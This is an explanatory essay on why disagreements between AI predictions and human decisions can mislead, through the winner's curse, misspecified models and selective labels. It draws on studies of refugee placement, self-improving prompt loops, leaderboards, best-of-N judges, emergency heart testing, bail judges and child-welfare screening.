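Together these seem sufficient, because the first three should keep systematic errors out of the predictions and the split should stop a chance error in the first model from recurring in the second.

Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples in which they are not. In the simpler one, a treatment's benefit rises in a straight line with the dose, peaks just short of the maximum dose and then drops to zero. Suppose the peak is at 99% of the maximum dose, and a researcher fits a straight line to unlimited data on random doses. The line's typical error is only about 6% of the peak benefit. But its highest prediction is at the maximum dose, so a researcher who relied on it would choose that dose, expecting nearly the peak benefit when the actual benefit is zero. A second line fitted to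 separate data would be identical. The model is misspecified, since a straight line cannot represent the drop.

The second example satisfies all four conditions. There are two locations, A and B, and each refugee has one characteristic, x, which averages zero. A refugee's outcome equals x in either location, so placement makes no difference. In the past, a lottery sent almost everyone to B.

The model gives x a general effect plus an extra effect at B. Among people at B, only the sum of the two effects matters, so the data from B can't separate them. The researcher fits the model by ridge regression, which keeps estimates stable by penalizing the sum of the squared effects. The penalty is 1² = 1 for a general effect of 1 with no extra effect, but ½² + ½² = ½ for two effects of one-half. If too few people went to A for their data to outweigh the penalty, the method splits the effect equally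 between the general and extra effects. Its predictions for B are still correct, but its predictions for A are half as far from zero as they should be.

| Refugee's x | True outcome, A or B | Predicted at A | Predicted at B | Model's choice | Predicted gain over B | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | A | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | A | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | B | 0 | 0 |
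| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | B | 0 | 0 |

The model assigns everyone with a negative x to A and predicts a large improvement for those worst off. If x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average predicted gain is 0.20, but the true gain is zero.

The first defense fails because nearly all the cases that test the model's accuracy are at B, where it is right. The new placements put half of the refugees at A, where it has hardly any data. Splitting the data doesn't help either, since both parts contain almost nobody at A and both models make the same error. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the dataset grows, the prediction error can shrink to zero while the false gain stays above about 0.13. In their proof, the share of people at A shrinks as the dataset grows. If that share stayed fixed, enough data would remove the false gain.

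An insurer's AI that had learned almost entirely from gasoline cars could likewise be accurate overall and still price every electric car's battery too low. A second AI trained on the same data would probably agree with it, which would look like confirmation.

### The reply from real placements

The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that the usual way of grading placement systems can indicate a large gain when there is none. They stress that this doesn't prove the real systems ineffective. They sent their critique to both teams before publishing it. A group that includes three of the 2018 researchers responded with new estimates from real US placements in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026).

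Their main check, inverse probability weighting, needs no predictions of employment. It uses only refugees whom the agency happened to send to the location the algorithm would have chosen, and measures how many found work. It weights each refugee by the inverse of the chance of such a match, so a match in a location that received 2% of refugees counts as 50 people. This works if the agency's choices were effectively random, which Bansak and colleagues argue they were. A second method, augmented weighting, starts from the model's predictions and corrects them using the errors observed among the matched refugees. A variant calculates the chance of a match separately for each location.

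The observed employment rate in the original data was 33.7%. The estimated gains from the 2018 placements were as follows.

| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | none given |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented weighting, by location | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

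Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result. They repeated the analysis with other settings and with a second dataset covering all of 2016. In that dataset, the estimated gains were 6.5 to 8.4 points using the model's own predictions and 1.6 to 19.7 points using the other methods. Every estimate was positive, but the datasets overlap, so the estimates are not independent confirmations.

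The estimates are better evidence that a gain exists than of how large it is. The interval for inverse probability weighting includes both no gain and a gain twice the original claim, so inflation of several points could easily go unnoticed. Bastani and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulation, where this method was right on average but varied too much to judge any one set of placements. They call this the "medium data" problem, in which some 30,000 records are enough to train a model that looks good but too few to check its choices without relying on the model itself.

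The two groups also differ on the effect of pulling a model's estimates toward an average, as most modern methods do. Bansak and colleagues suggest that this made their models understate how much locations differ for a given person, so the best placements may have been better than predicted. In the example with locations A and B, the same kind of pull created a difference that did not exist. Both effects are possible because pulling all the estimates in evenly makes the best option look less good, while pulling in only those with little data can make a poorly understood option look like the best.

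### Systems that keep their own best scorer

Researchers can also measure inflation in working AI systems by giving them questions with known answers. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, tries them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used in the selection.

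In the main study, which was planned in advance, the final version's score on the selection questions exceeded its accuracy on the held-out ones by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The table shows gains from two further experiments. In one, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, refined instructions that were already good. In the other, the optimizer GEPA improved a simple starting program. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school math problems.

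| System and task | Selection questions | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, question types | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, question types | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, bank queries | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, bank queries | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, math problems | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |

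The loops also test the theory. Hu and Tang predicted how much of the best rewrite's measured advantage over the others in its round was real, using a formula equivalent to 1 − λ, with the spread of true quality in place of the human's error and measurement noise in place of the AI's. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the measured advantage was real, depending on the model and task. Across all the set sizes they tried, the predicted fraction differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average. The prediction was too high where true quality had heavy tails, because a few disastrous rewrites widen the spread without making the good ones easier to tell apart. Using the actual distribution of quality instead of a normal curve cut the average difference to 0.034.

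Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final instructions. A standard significance test rejected so many useful changes that it lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain in two settings. Another rule, which chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, did 1.6 points worse than simply keeping the highest-scoring version, though that difference could be due to chance.

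Correcting the reported gain took a smaller budget than correcting the choices between instructions. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions, which took a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 questions. This removed the average inflation and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

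### Leaderboards

Public rankings of AI models use more questions and show less inflation. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation by repeatedly drawing a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. They measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then rescaled the average excess to the full number of tasks.

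On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 systems were tied for first at 79.2% in early 2026. The estimated inflation in that top score was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest estimates were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

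Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated leaderboards in which they knew each system's true score. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average before correction and 0.21 afterward. The typical error for a single winner fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes most of the average inflation but does not adjust for how lucky a particular winner was. Using more tasks also reduces the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many.

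These figures are a poor guide to how inflated the gaps in a list of flagged cases are. A leaderboard score averages hundreds of tasks, so much of the luck cancels out before anyone picks a winner. The gap on an insurance claim usually comes from a single AI estimate, so the error in that estimate hasn't been averaged out.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Many AI systems use best-of-N selection, in which the system writes several answers to a request and returns the one that a second model, the judge, scores highest. This is similar in form to an audit, since one fallible model chooses among several answers to the same question.

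A judge that agrees well with people overall can still be bad at choosing the best answer to a particular request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 requests with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all answers, but choosing the answers it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between requests, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same one. Similarly, an insurer's AI could have a high correlation with repair bills just by recognizing that luxury cars cost more to fix, but that correlation would be little evidence of whether the AI or the adjuster is right about a particular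 car.

In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) simulated answers with true quality between 0 and 1 and a judge whose scores varied each time it read the same answer. Using the same scores to choose an answer and to estimate its quality overstated that quality by 0.02 to 0.43, depending on how noisy the judge was and how many scores it gave each answer. Their remedy is to set aside one score per answer, choose an answer using the other scores, and estimate its quality from its set-aside score. Repeating this with each score set aside in turn and averaging the results gives an estimate that is right on average.

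The held-out method can make individual estimates less precise. In a simulation with eight answers, 16 scores each and two answers tied for best, it had a mean squared error of 0.118, compared with 0.063 for reusing the scores. In some other settings, the held-out method was more precise. A simpler option is to pick the winner with all the existing scores, then ask the judge to score that answer again.

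Both remedies require the judge's errors to be independent from one reading to the next. The held-out estimate was too high by 0.04 when Shah and Li gave the repeated scores a correlation of 0.1, and by 0.24 when the correlation was 0.8. A fresh score from the same judge can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as overrating long answers. Shah and Li did not test real judges, so how much such judges repeat their errors is an open question.

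### What the experimenter has to assume

A simulation cannot show how large an AI's errors are in real use, because the experimenter sets their size. Changing two settings made Shah and Li's inflation figures vary twentyfold. Bastani and colleagues' 60% figure also depends on how they generated their simulated refugees, and the real placement data neither confirm nor rule out inflation on that scale.

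The experiments with language models avoid some of this, since the systems and their mistakes are real. But Hu and Tang tested models with at most 27 billion parameters on tasks with clear right answers. The leaderboard correction accounts for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains, but not for other causes of inflation, such as a model having seen the answers in training. None of these results shows how large an AI's errors are when it assesses a damaged car or a patient's scan, or how often they are very large. Measuring that requires real cases in which someone later recorded the true answer.

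## Doctors and judges tested against what happened later

Hospital and court records can show whether a patient sent home from the emergency room had serious heart trouble in the next month, or whether a defendant released before trial returned to court. Economists have used these outcomes to find out which was right when a doctor or judge disagreed with a predictive model. The best-known studies used older models, mostly regressions and collections of decision trees fitted to records from 2008 to 2015. But this check does not depend on how good the model is, so it also applies to newer systems.

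### The model nominates and the outcomes decide

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined how doctors at a large, top-ranked American hospital chose which patients to test for a heart attack, meaning here a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Their data covered 246,265 emergency visits between 2010 and 2015. Doctors cannot confirm a blockage in the emergency room. That requires catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks at an X-ray. The procedure costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. Some patients have a cheaper stress test first. Doctors ordered at least one of the two tests after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the patients they tested went on to have a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

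Their model estimated each patient's chance of a positive result from 16,405 pieces of information available on arrival, such as age, past diagnoses, old laboratory results and the main symptom. They trained it on most of the patients and held the rest back.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model only to pick out groups of patients, held back from its training data, in whom doctors might have erred. They then judged the doctors' decisions by the patients' later health, rather than counting every untested high-risk patient as a mistake. They call a group over-tested if its tests find too little to justify their cost, and under-tested if its untested patients go on to have serious heart trouble more often than is acceptable under medical guidelines.

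Both conditions concern only what happened to the patients. If the model is poor, the patients in its high-risk group will have ordinary outcomes, and the researchers will find no mistakes by the doctors. A poor model can therefore lead researchers to overlook real mistakes but, chance aside, it can't lead them to find false ones. The rule also removes the optimizer's curse, because an overestimate may put a patient in the high-risk group but doesn't affect whether that patient falls ill. An insurer would follow the same rule by using its AI to choose 50 claims and then comparing the adjusters' estimates with the final repair bills, without using the AI's figures.

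The difficulty is that the human's decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

| Decision | Model's estimate | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tests | Low risk | The test result |
| Doctor doesn't test | High risk | No test result, only later health |
| Judge releases | High risk | Whether the defendant returned to court |
| Judge detains | Low risk | Nothing about what the defendant would have done |

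When doctors had ordered a test, the predicted risk could be checked directly against the result. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used these results to estimate the cost per year of life saved, assuming, based on clinical trials, that prompt treatment reduces the harm of a blockage by a quarter. Testing as a whole cost $89,714 per year of life saved, below the common $150,000 limit for worthwhile care. However, 62% of the tests exceeded that limit, and the fifth with the lowest predicted risk cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved.

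### Patients the doctors did not test

The model also disagreed with doctors about many untested patients. If its estimates were right, testing the high-risk patients among them would have produced 2,738 positive results. The tests that doctors ordered for the held-back patients produced 266.

Taken at face value, these numbers mean the doctors missed at least nine out of ten heart attacks. Before hospitals used these tests widely, emergency departments missed between 2% and 11%. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call the model's figure implausibly large and attribute it to private information. The model was trained on tested patients, whom doctors had often chosen because of something missing from its data, such as how they looked or what they said. Untested patients with the same recorded history had usually given doctors less cause for worry.

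The researchers checked this explanation with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which they had for some of the patients. Doctors see these recordings of the heart's electrical activity within minutes, but research datasets usually lack them. Certain features of an ECG predicted both whether the doctor ordered a test and whether the test was positive, even among patients with the same predicted risk, so the doctors were using the ECGs well. When the researchers added the ECGs to the model, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors also see many other things about a patient that the model lacks.

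This inflation comes from who received a test, not from chance, so it would not shrink with more data of the same kind or a second model trained on the same records.

Later health outcomes showed that some of the disagreement was real. The researchers looked for major cardiac events within 30 days of the visit: a delayed diagnosis of a blockage with damage to the heart, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%. The cutoffs for the groups below divide the tested patients into ten equal parts, so few untested patients fall in the top groups.

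| Untested patients | Share of all untested | Cardiac event within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible | 100% | 1.1% |
| Second-highest risk group | 0.75% | 6.8% |
| Highest risk group | 0.15% | 15.6% |

By these figures, the highest group contains only about 90 visits and 14 events, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 25%, which is still far above 2%. The top four groups, with 6.9% of the untested patients, all had rates above the threshold. Deaths come from national data, but the hospital's records show other events only for patients who came back to the same health system, so some of those events will be missing.

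About 84% of the patients in the highest group had no cardiac event within 30 days. The doctors' mistake was not testing a group whose risk justified a test, and the outcomes can't show which individuals had a blockage. The 15.6% event rate also can't be compared directly with the model's predictions, because the model predicted positive tests. Some blockages cause no event within 30 days, and some events have other causes.

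A doctor might have recognized the danger but skipped the test because the patient was too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded people aged 80 or over, people with a poor prognosis, and untested patients whose records showed that a doctor suspected heart damage. The remaining high-risk patients averaged 58.5 years old, close to the tested patients' average of 57.8 and ten years younger than patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment.

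The researchers also looked at patients without an ECG, which doctors order for anyone they suspect of having a heart attack, however frail, because it guides medication and monitoring. If doctors had knowingly left frail patients untested, the high-risk patients without an ECG should have been safe. In the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 4.3% of untested patients without an ECG had a cardiac event, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients. Among those without a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, the figure was 6.6%. Doctors' suspicions were therefore partly informative, but some patients they did not suspect still had cardiac events.

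### Comparing busy and sparing shifts

A high rate of heart trouble doesn't prove that a test would have helped. The best way to find out would be to test some high-risk patients at random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for a close substitute in the hospital's staffing. The nurses who first assess a patient can influence whether the doctor orders a test, for instance by mentioning that someone with chest pain is sweating. Which nurses a patient sees depends on when the patient arrives, and patients seen by some teams get more tests.

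For each patient, the researchers calculated the share of other patients on the same shift who were tested. Leaving out the patient's own test keeps that patient's condition from affecting the measure. They then compared the health of patients who arrived on shifts with high and low testing rates, adjusting for the year, week, day of the week, hour and predicted risk.

Across all patients, more testing made no clear difference to deaths or later heart problems. Among patients in the highest fifth of predicted risk, the death rate within a year was about 2.5 percentage points lower for those seen on the shifts with the most testing than for those seen on the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third. Averaging over all patients had hidden the benefit to the few who needed a test.

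The comparison assumes that patients on different shifts are alike, apart from what the adjustments cover. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found no significant differences in age, sex, income or risk factors for heart disease, and only a tiny difference in predicted risk. The comparison also assumes that the shift affects long-term health only through testing, but a team that orders more tests may be more careful in other ways too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that such care should have helped low-risk patients as well, though careful nursing might help the sickest patients most.

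The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. High-risk patients who arrived on a Monday evening had a 16.8% chance of being tested on the shifts that tested least and a 19.9% chance on those that tested most. If those three extra tests per 100 patients explained the whole fall in deaths, about four in five of them would have had to save a life within the year. The paper's other estimate, which allows for larger differences between shifts than the simple measure can detect, puts the testing rate for the highest-risk patients at 5.8% in the lowest quarter of shifts and 32.3% in the highest. On that estimate, one extra test in ten would have had to save a life, which is still a high rate.

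The comparison also provides no information about patients whom no shift would have tested, so the researchers did not propose testing everyone in the high-risk groups. Their most cautious simulation raised the testing rate for the highest-risk fifth to that of the quarter of shifts that tested most, which increased the number of tests by about 16%. A second simulation applied the results of tested patients to untested ones and nearly doubled the number of tests, so even with outcome data, estimates of how much the doctors under-tested differ sixfold.

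Medicare claims from across the United States gave similar results. In about 4.4 million visits by older patients, 52.6% of tests were not worth their cost, and the number of under-tested patients was at least 17.9% of the number tested. The claims do not include ECGs, laboratory results or arrival times, so the researchers could not repeat the frailty check or the comparison of shifts.

They also looked for a pattern in the mistakes. They built a series of models from the recorded facts, each with a different number of variables. The model that best predicted test results used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49. The extra information in the larger model helped predict which tests would be positive but had no detectable effect on whom doctors tested. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, testing patients who had it far more often than others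 with the same predicted risk. A specific, plausible cause like this is some further evidence that the surviving disagreements are human errors.

### Defendants the judges detained

Missing outcomes are harder to replace in bail decisions than in medical testing. An untested patient still leaves the hospital and either falls ill or doesn't. But if a judge expects a defendant to miss court and detains that person until trial, the defendant never gets the chance to, and nobody learns whether the judge was right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. An outcome, or label, exists only for the people a decision-maker selected, and they are not a random sample.

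The simplest remedy, assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded history, repeats the mistake behind the 2,738 heart attacks. If a judge detained one of two defendants with similar records because of something that happened in the courtroom, that defendant was probably the greater risk. A model trained only on released defendants would underestimate that risk and count the detention as an error.

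Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. New York City's courts assign cases to judges almost at random within a given courtroom and shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can have the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judges' 90 to detain. They know how all the remaining 80 behaved, and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judges released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, it chose the additional detentions better than the strict judges did.

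This comparison relies entirely on observed outcomes, but it can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judges. It can't identify people who would have been safe to release but were detained by every judge. The algorithm also starts from a group that lenient judges have already screened using what they saw in court, so a good result reflects the judges' knowledge as well as the algorithm's predictions.

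Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated the algorithm's decisions across all defendants. The simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25% without detaining more people, or reduce detentions by up to about 42% without increasing crime. These larger claims require estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the evidence for them is weaker than the comparison between strict and lenient judges.

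Rambachan also points out that the study pooled the decisions of many judges, so calling the result a prediction mistake assumes that they all had the same goals and equally good private information. If one judge is lenient with young defendants and another is strict, their combined record looks inconsistent even when each judge predicts well.

### A test for one judge at a time

Rambachan's method tests, for each judge separately, whether any private information, combined with any goals within stated limits, could justify the judge's decisions. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied it to the 25 judges with the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, who together decided 243,118 cases.

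As in the heart study, the model is used only to form groups. Rambachan and Ludwig trained it on defendants released by other judges, then used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten groups by predicted chance of missing court. The conclusions depend on how the people in each group behaved.

The lenient judges' records also put an upper limit on how many of the defendants detained by stricter judges would have missed court. Suppose the lenient judges released 90 of every 100 defendants in a low-risk group, and eight of the 90 missed court. Even if all ten detained defendants would have missed court too, the total would be only 18 in 100. Suppose a stricter judge released 50 of 100 similar defendants, and three of them missed court. At most 15 of the 50 defendants this judge detained, or 30%, would have missed court.

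Suppose the same judge also released some defendants from a high-risk group, and 40% of them missed court. The judge has then detained other defendants who would have missed court at most 30% of the time. Someone who predicts accurately and releases everyone below a fixed level of risk can't produce this result, because everyone released would be below that level and everyone detained above it, whatever group the model had put them in. Private information could change which defendants the judge releases, but it couldn't make the released defendants riskier on average than the detained ones.

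A judge may accept more risk from some defendants than from others, so Rambachan and Ludwig compared only defendants who shared the characteristics that might affect the judge's goals. They repeated the test with different lists of those characteristics.

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's goals | Judges who fail the test | After correction for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
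| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would, on average, fail about one of 25 perfectly accurate judges. After the correction, between five and eight judges still fail. This is a minimum, because a judge fails only if no permitted explanation fits, so one who makes many mistakes can still pass.

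The share of judges who fail also depends on what they are supposed to predict. When the researchers counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64% of the judges failed. When they let judges weigh missed court dates, nonviolent crime and violent crime separately, the figure returned to at least 20%, because a judge's decisions are easier to justify when the test allows more possible goals.

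The judges erred at the extremes of predicted risk because they treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Every judge passed in the six middle groups. Finding errors at the extremes is consistent with the warning about large gaps, because the researchers assessed each group by how its many defendants behaved. The model's errors about individuals partly averaged out, and no error it made about a whole group could create a violation.

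A judge's goals could still depend on something missing from the records. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances. If having a family made defendants more likely to miss court and also made the judge more reluctant to detain them, the judge could fail the test despite predicting well. The study also covers only Black and white defendants, and New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

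### Newer models that read the heart trace

Adding the ECG to Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model lowered its estimates, which suggests that a system that reads ECGs directly might solve their problem. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) tested three ECG foundation models, which are large networks trained on many recordings and then adapted to a particular task. They trained the models further to predict which catheterized patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Then they checked the predictions against major cardiac events over the next 30 days in patients who had neither a catheterization nor a stress test.

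Accuracy here is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. A coin toss scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on catheterized patients but between 0.38 and 0.48 on untested ones. Among the patients an audit of missed heart attacks would examine, safer patients tended to get higher scores.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to kinds of heart disease that an ECG can't show. Suppose that 10% of emergency patients have such hidden disease, whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors catheterize 80% of those with hidden disease, because of their symptoms or blood tests, and 5% of the rest. Then 64% of the catheterized patients with a normal ECG have heart disease, but only 2% of the uncatheterized ones do. Suppose also that 40% of patients with an abnormal ECG have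 heart disease, hidden or visible on the ECG, and that doctors can't tell which ones when they choose whom to catheterize. A model trained on catheterized patients would learn that the risk is 64% with a normal ECG and 40% with an abnormal one, which is correct for those patients. Among uncatheterized patients, an abnormal ECG means the higher risk, 40% compared with 2% for a normal one.

The model in this example makes no statistical error, and more patients or a larger network would not help. In the researchers' simulations, the reversal required both selective testing and undetectable disease. When testing was highly selective, the model became worse than a coin toss once hidden disease made up about 35% to 40% of all cases. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones did not prevent the reversal when the weights used only the ECG, but it did when they included information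 that doctors had and the model didn't. A real hospital would rarely have that information on record.

The researchers also trained models on a Chinese dataset of patients whose heart arteries had all been imaged. Each model was trained to predict a different diagnosis. They then tested the models on the American patients.

| Diagnosis used in training | Accuracy for treatment, catheterized patients | Accuracy for cardiac events, untested patients |
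|---|---|---|
| Sudden full blockage of an artery | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG sign | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Heart attack without that sign | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Unstable angina (poor blood flow without detectable heart damage) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Either kind of heart attack, or unstable angina | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Anyone choosing among these models by their accuracy on catheterized patients would pick the last one, which is almost useless on untested patients. The model trained on full blockages did best on untested patients. The share of them who had a cardiac event rose from 2.7% in its lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in its highest. For the unstable angina model, that share fell from 34.3% to 5.7%.

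The model trained on heart attacks without the classic sign fits the explanation less neatly, because these heart attacks can also occur with a normal ECG, yet the model held up nearly as well as the best one. The outcome is also imperfect. Cardiac events followed 12.7% of these untested visits, compared with 1.1% in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data, so the two studies must have defined events or excluded patients differently. Doctors may have known that some of these patients had heart disease but judged them too ill for catheterization.

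Mullainathan and Obermeyer's older model overestimated the risk of untested patients but still ranked them in roughly the right order. This may be because, besides learning from tested patients, it used predictions of cardiac events learned from untested ones. In both studies, the researchers had to follow patients whom doctors had not tested to find out how far to trust the model.

### When the outcome never arrives

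Recent theory is mostly about how much remains unknown when outcomes are missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers whether algorithms can improve on human decisions when the human has information the algorithm lacks. In that case, for certain measures of loss, the data give only a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires two assumptions. The first is that among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. The second is that people of every kind had some chance of selection. The first assumption rules out the private information that made the heart model exaggerate.

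*Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the average loss in the worst cases. It also works out which missing outcomes would narrow the range most for the cost of collecting them, so an organization could decide where to collect more. A hospital could do this by testing some patients it would normally send home, but a court would have to release some defendants it would normally detain to learn what they would do.

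Sometimes the missing outcomes can't be collected. If doctors end life support because they expect no recovery, nobody will know whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery when treatment decisions hide outcomes this way. It scores the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and for the others it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. An expert who shares the treating doctors' pessimism would confirm their mistakes, and a model that correctly disagreed with both would look wrong.

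## Live systems in which staff and AI overrule each other

The doctors and judges in those studies decided without seeing the model's answer, and researchers made the comparison years later. In many workplaces, staff now see an AI's answer while they are deciding and can overrule it, or an AI reads their decision and raises an alert. A disagreement that remains after this is different from one an auditor finds in old files, because someone may have considered the AI's answer and rejected it.

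### Judges who depart from a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Before each hearing, the judge receives a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The judge can overrule the recommendation for any reason. Between 2016 and 2020, the city's 62 judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

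Some judges overrule the algorithm because they predict risk differently, and others because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate these two reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would have the same misconduct rate (missed court dates or new arrests) as the algorithm, however lenient the judge was.

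The judge will have detained some of the 80% of defendants the algorithm would release, so the selective-labels problem arises again: no one knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this because the court assigns judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. For each cutoff in the risk score, they plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share that judge released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Many judges already released nearly everyone. Without the random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

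After allowing for luck in each judge's record, the researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

This is an estimate of the algorithm's true edge, since it depends on what defendants did and not on the algorithm's predictions. It doesn't give flag precision, because nobody can tell which of a judge's detentions were mistakes. It is consistent with the much lower share of New York judges who failed Rambachan and Ludwig's stricter test, since here a judge only had to have a worse record than the algorithm. The comparison assumes that judges want only to prevent misconduct, which is the only goal the law in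 this city allows them. The results were similar when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The pattern of disagreement was almost no help in telling who was right. The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so an auditor working from the recorded facts would have flagged both groups alike. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

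The differences between judges persisted over time. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half. An organization with enough outcome data could therefore learn whose overrides to trust, even if it could not judge any single override.

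### Call workers who saw the wrong score

A software fault in a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what staff do when the AI is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the call a mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

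For more than a year, the software sometimes filled in zeros for facts that were in the county's records, such as a family's past contact with the authorities. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were equal or close, but some were far off.

The workers paid attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label by the corrected scores, up from 58% before. But they overruled it more often when it was wrong. They did not investigate 34% of all the calls that carried the mandatory label, and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. The share of wrong labels was therefore about a quarter higher among the labels they overruled than among all mandatory labels. An auditor who treated each overruled label as a probable human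 mistake would have collected a disproportionate share of the tool's errors, as the theory predicts.

The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Visits to the families supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

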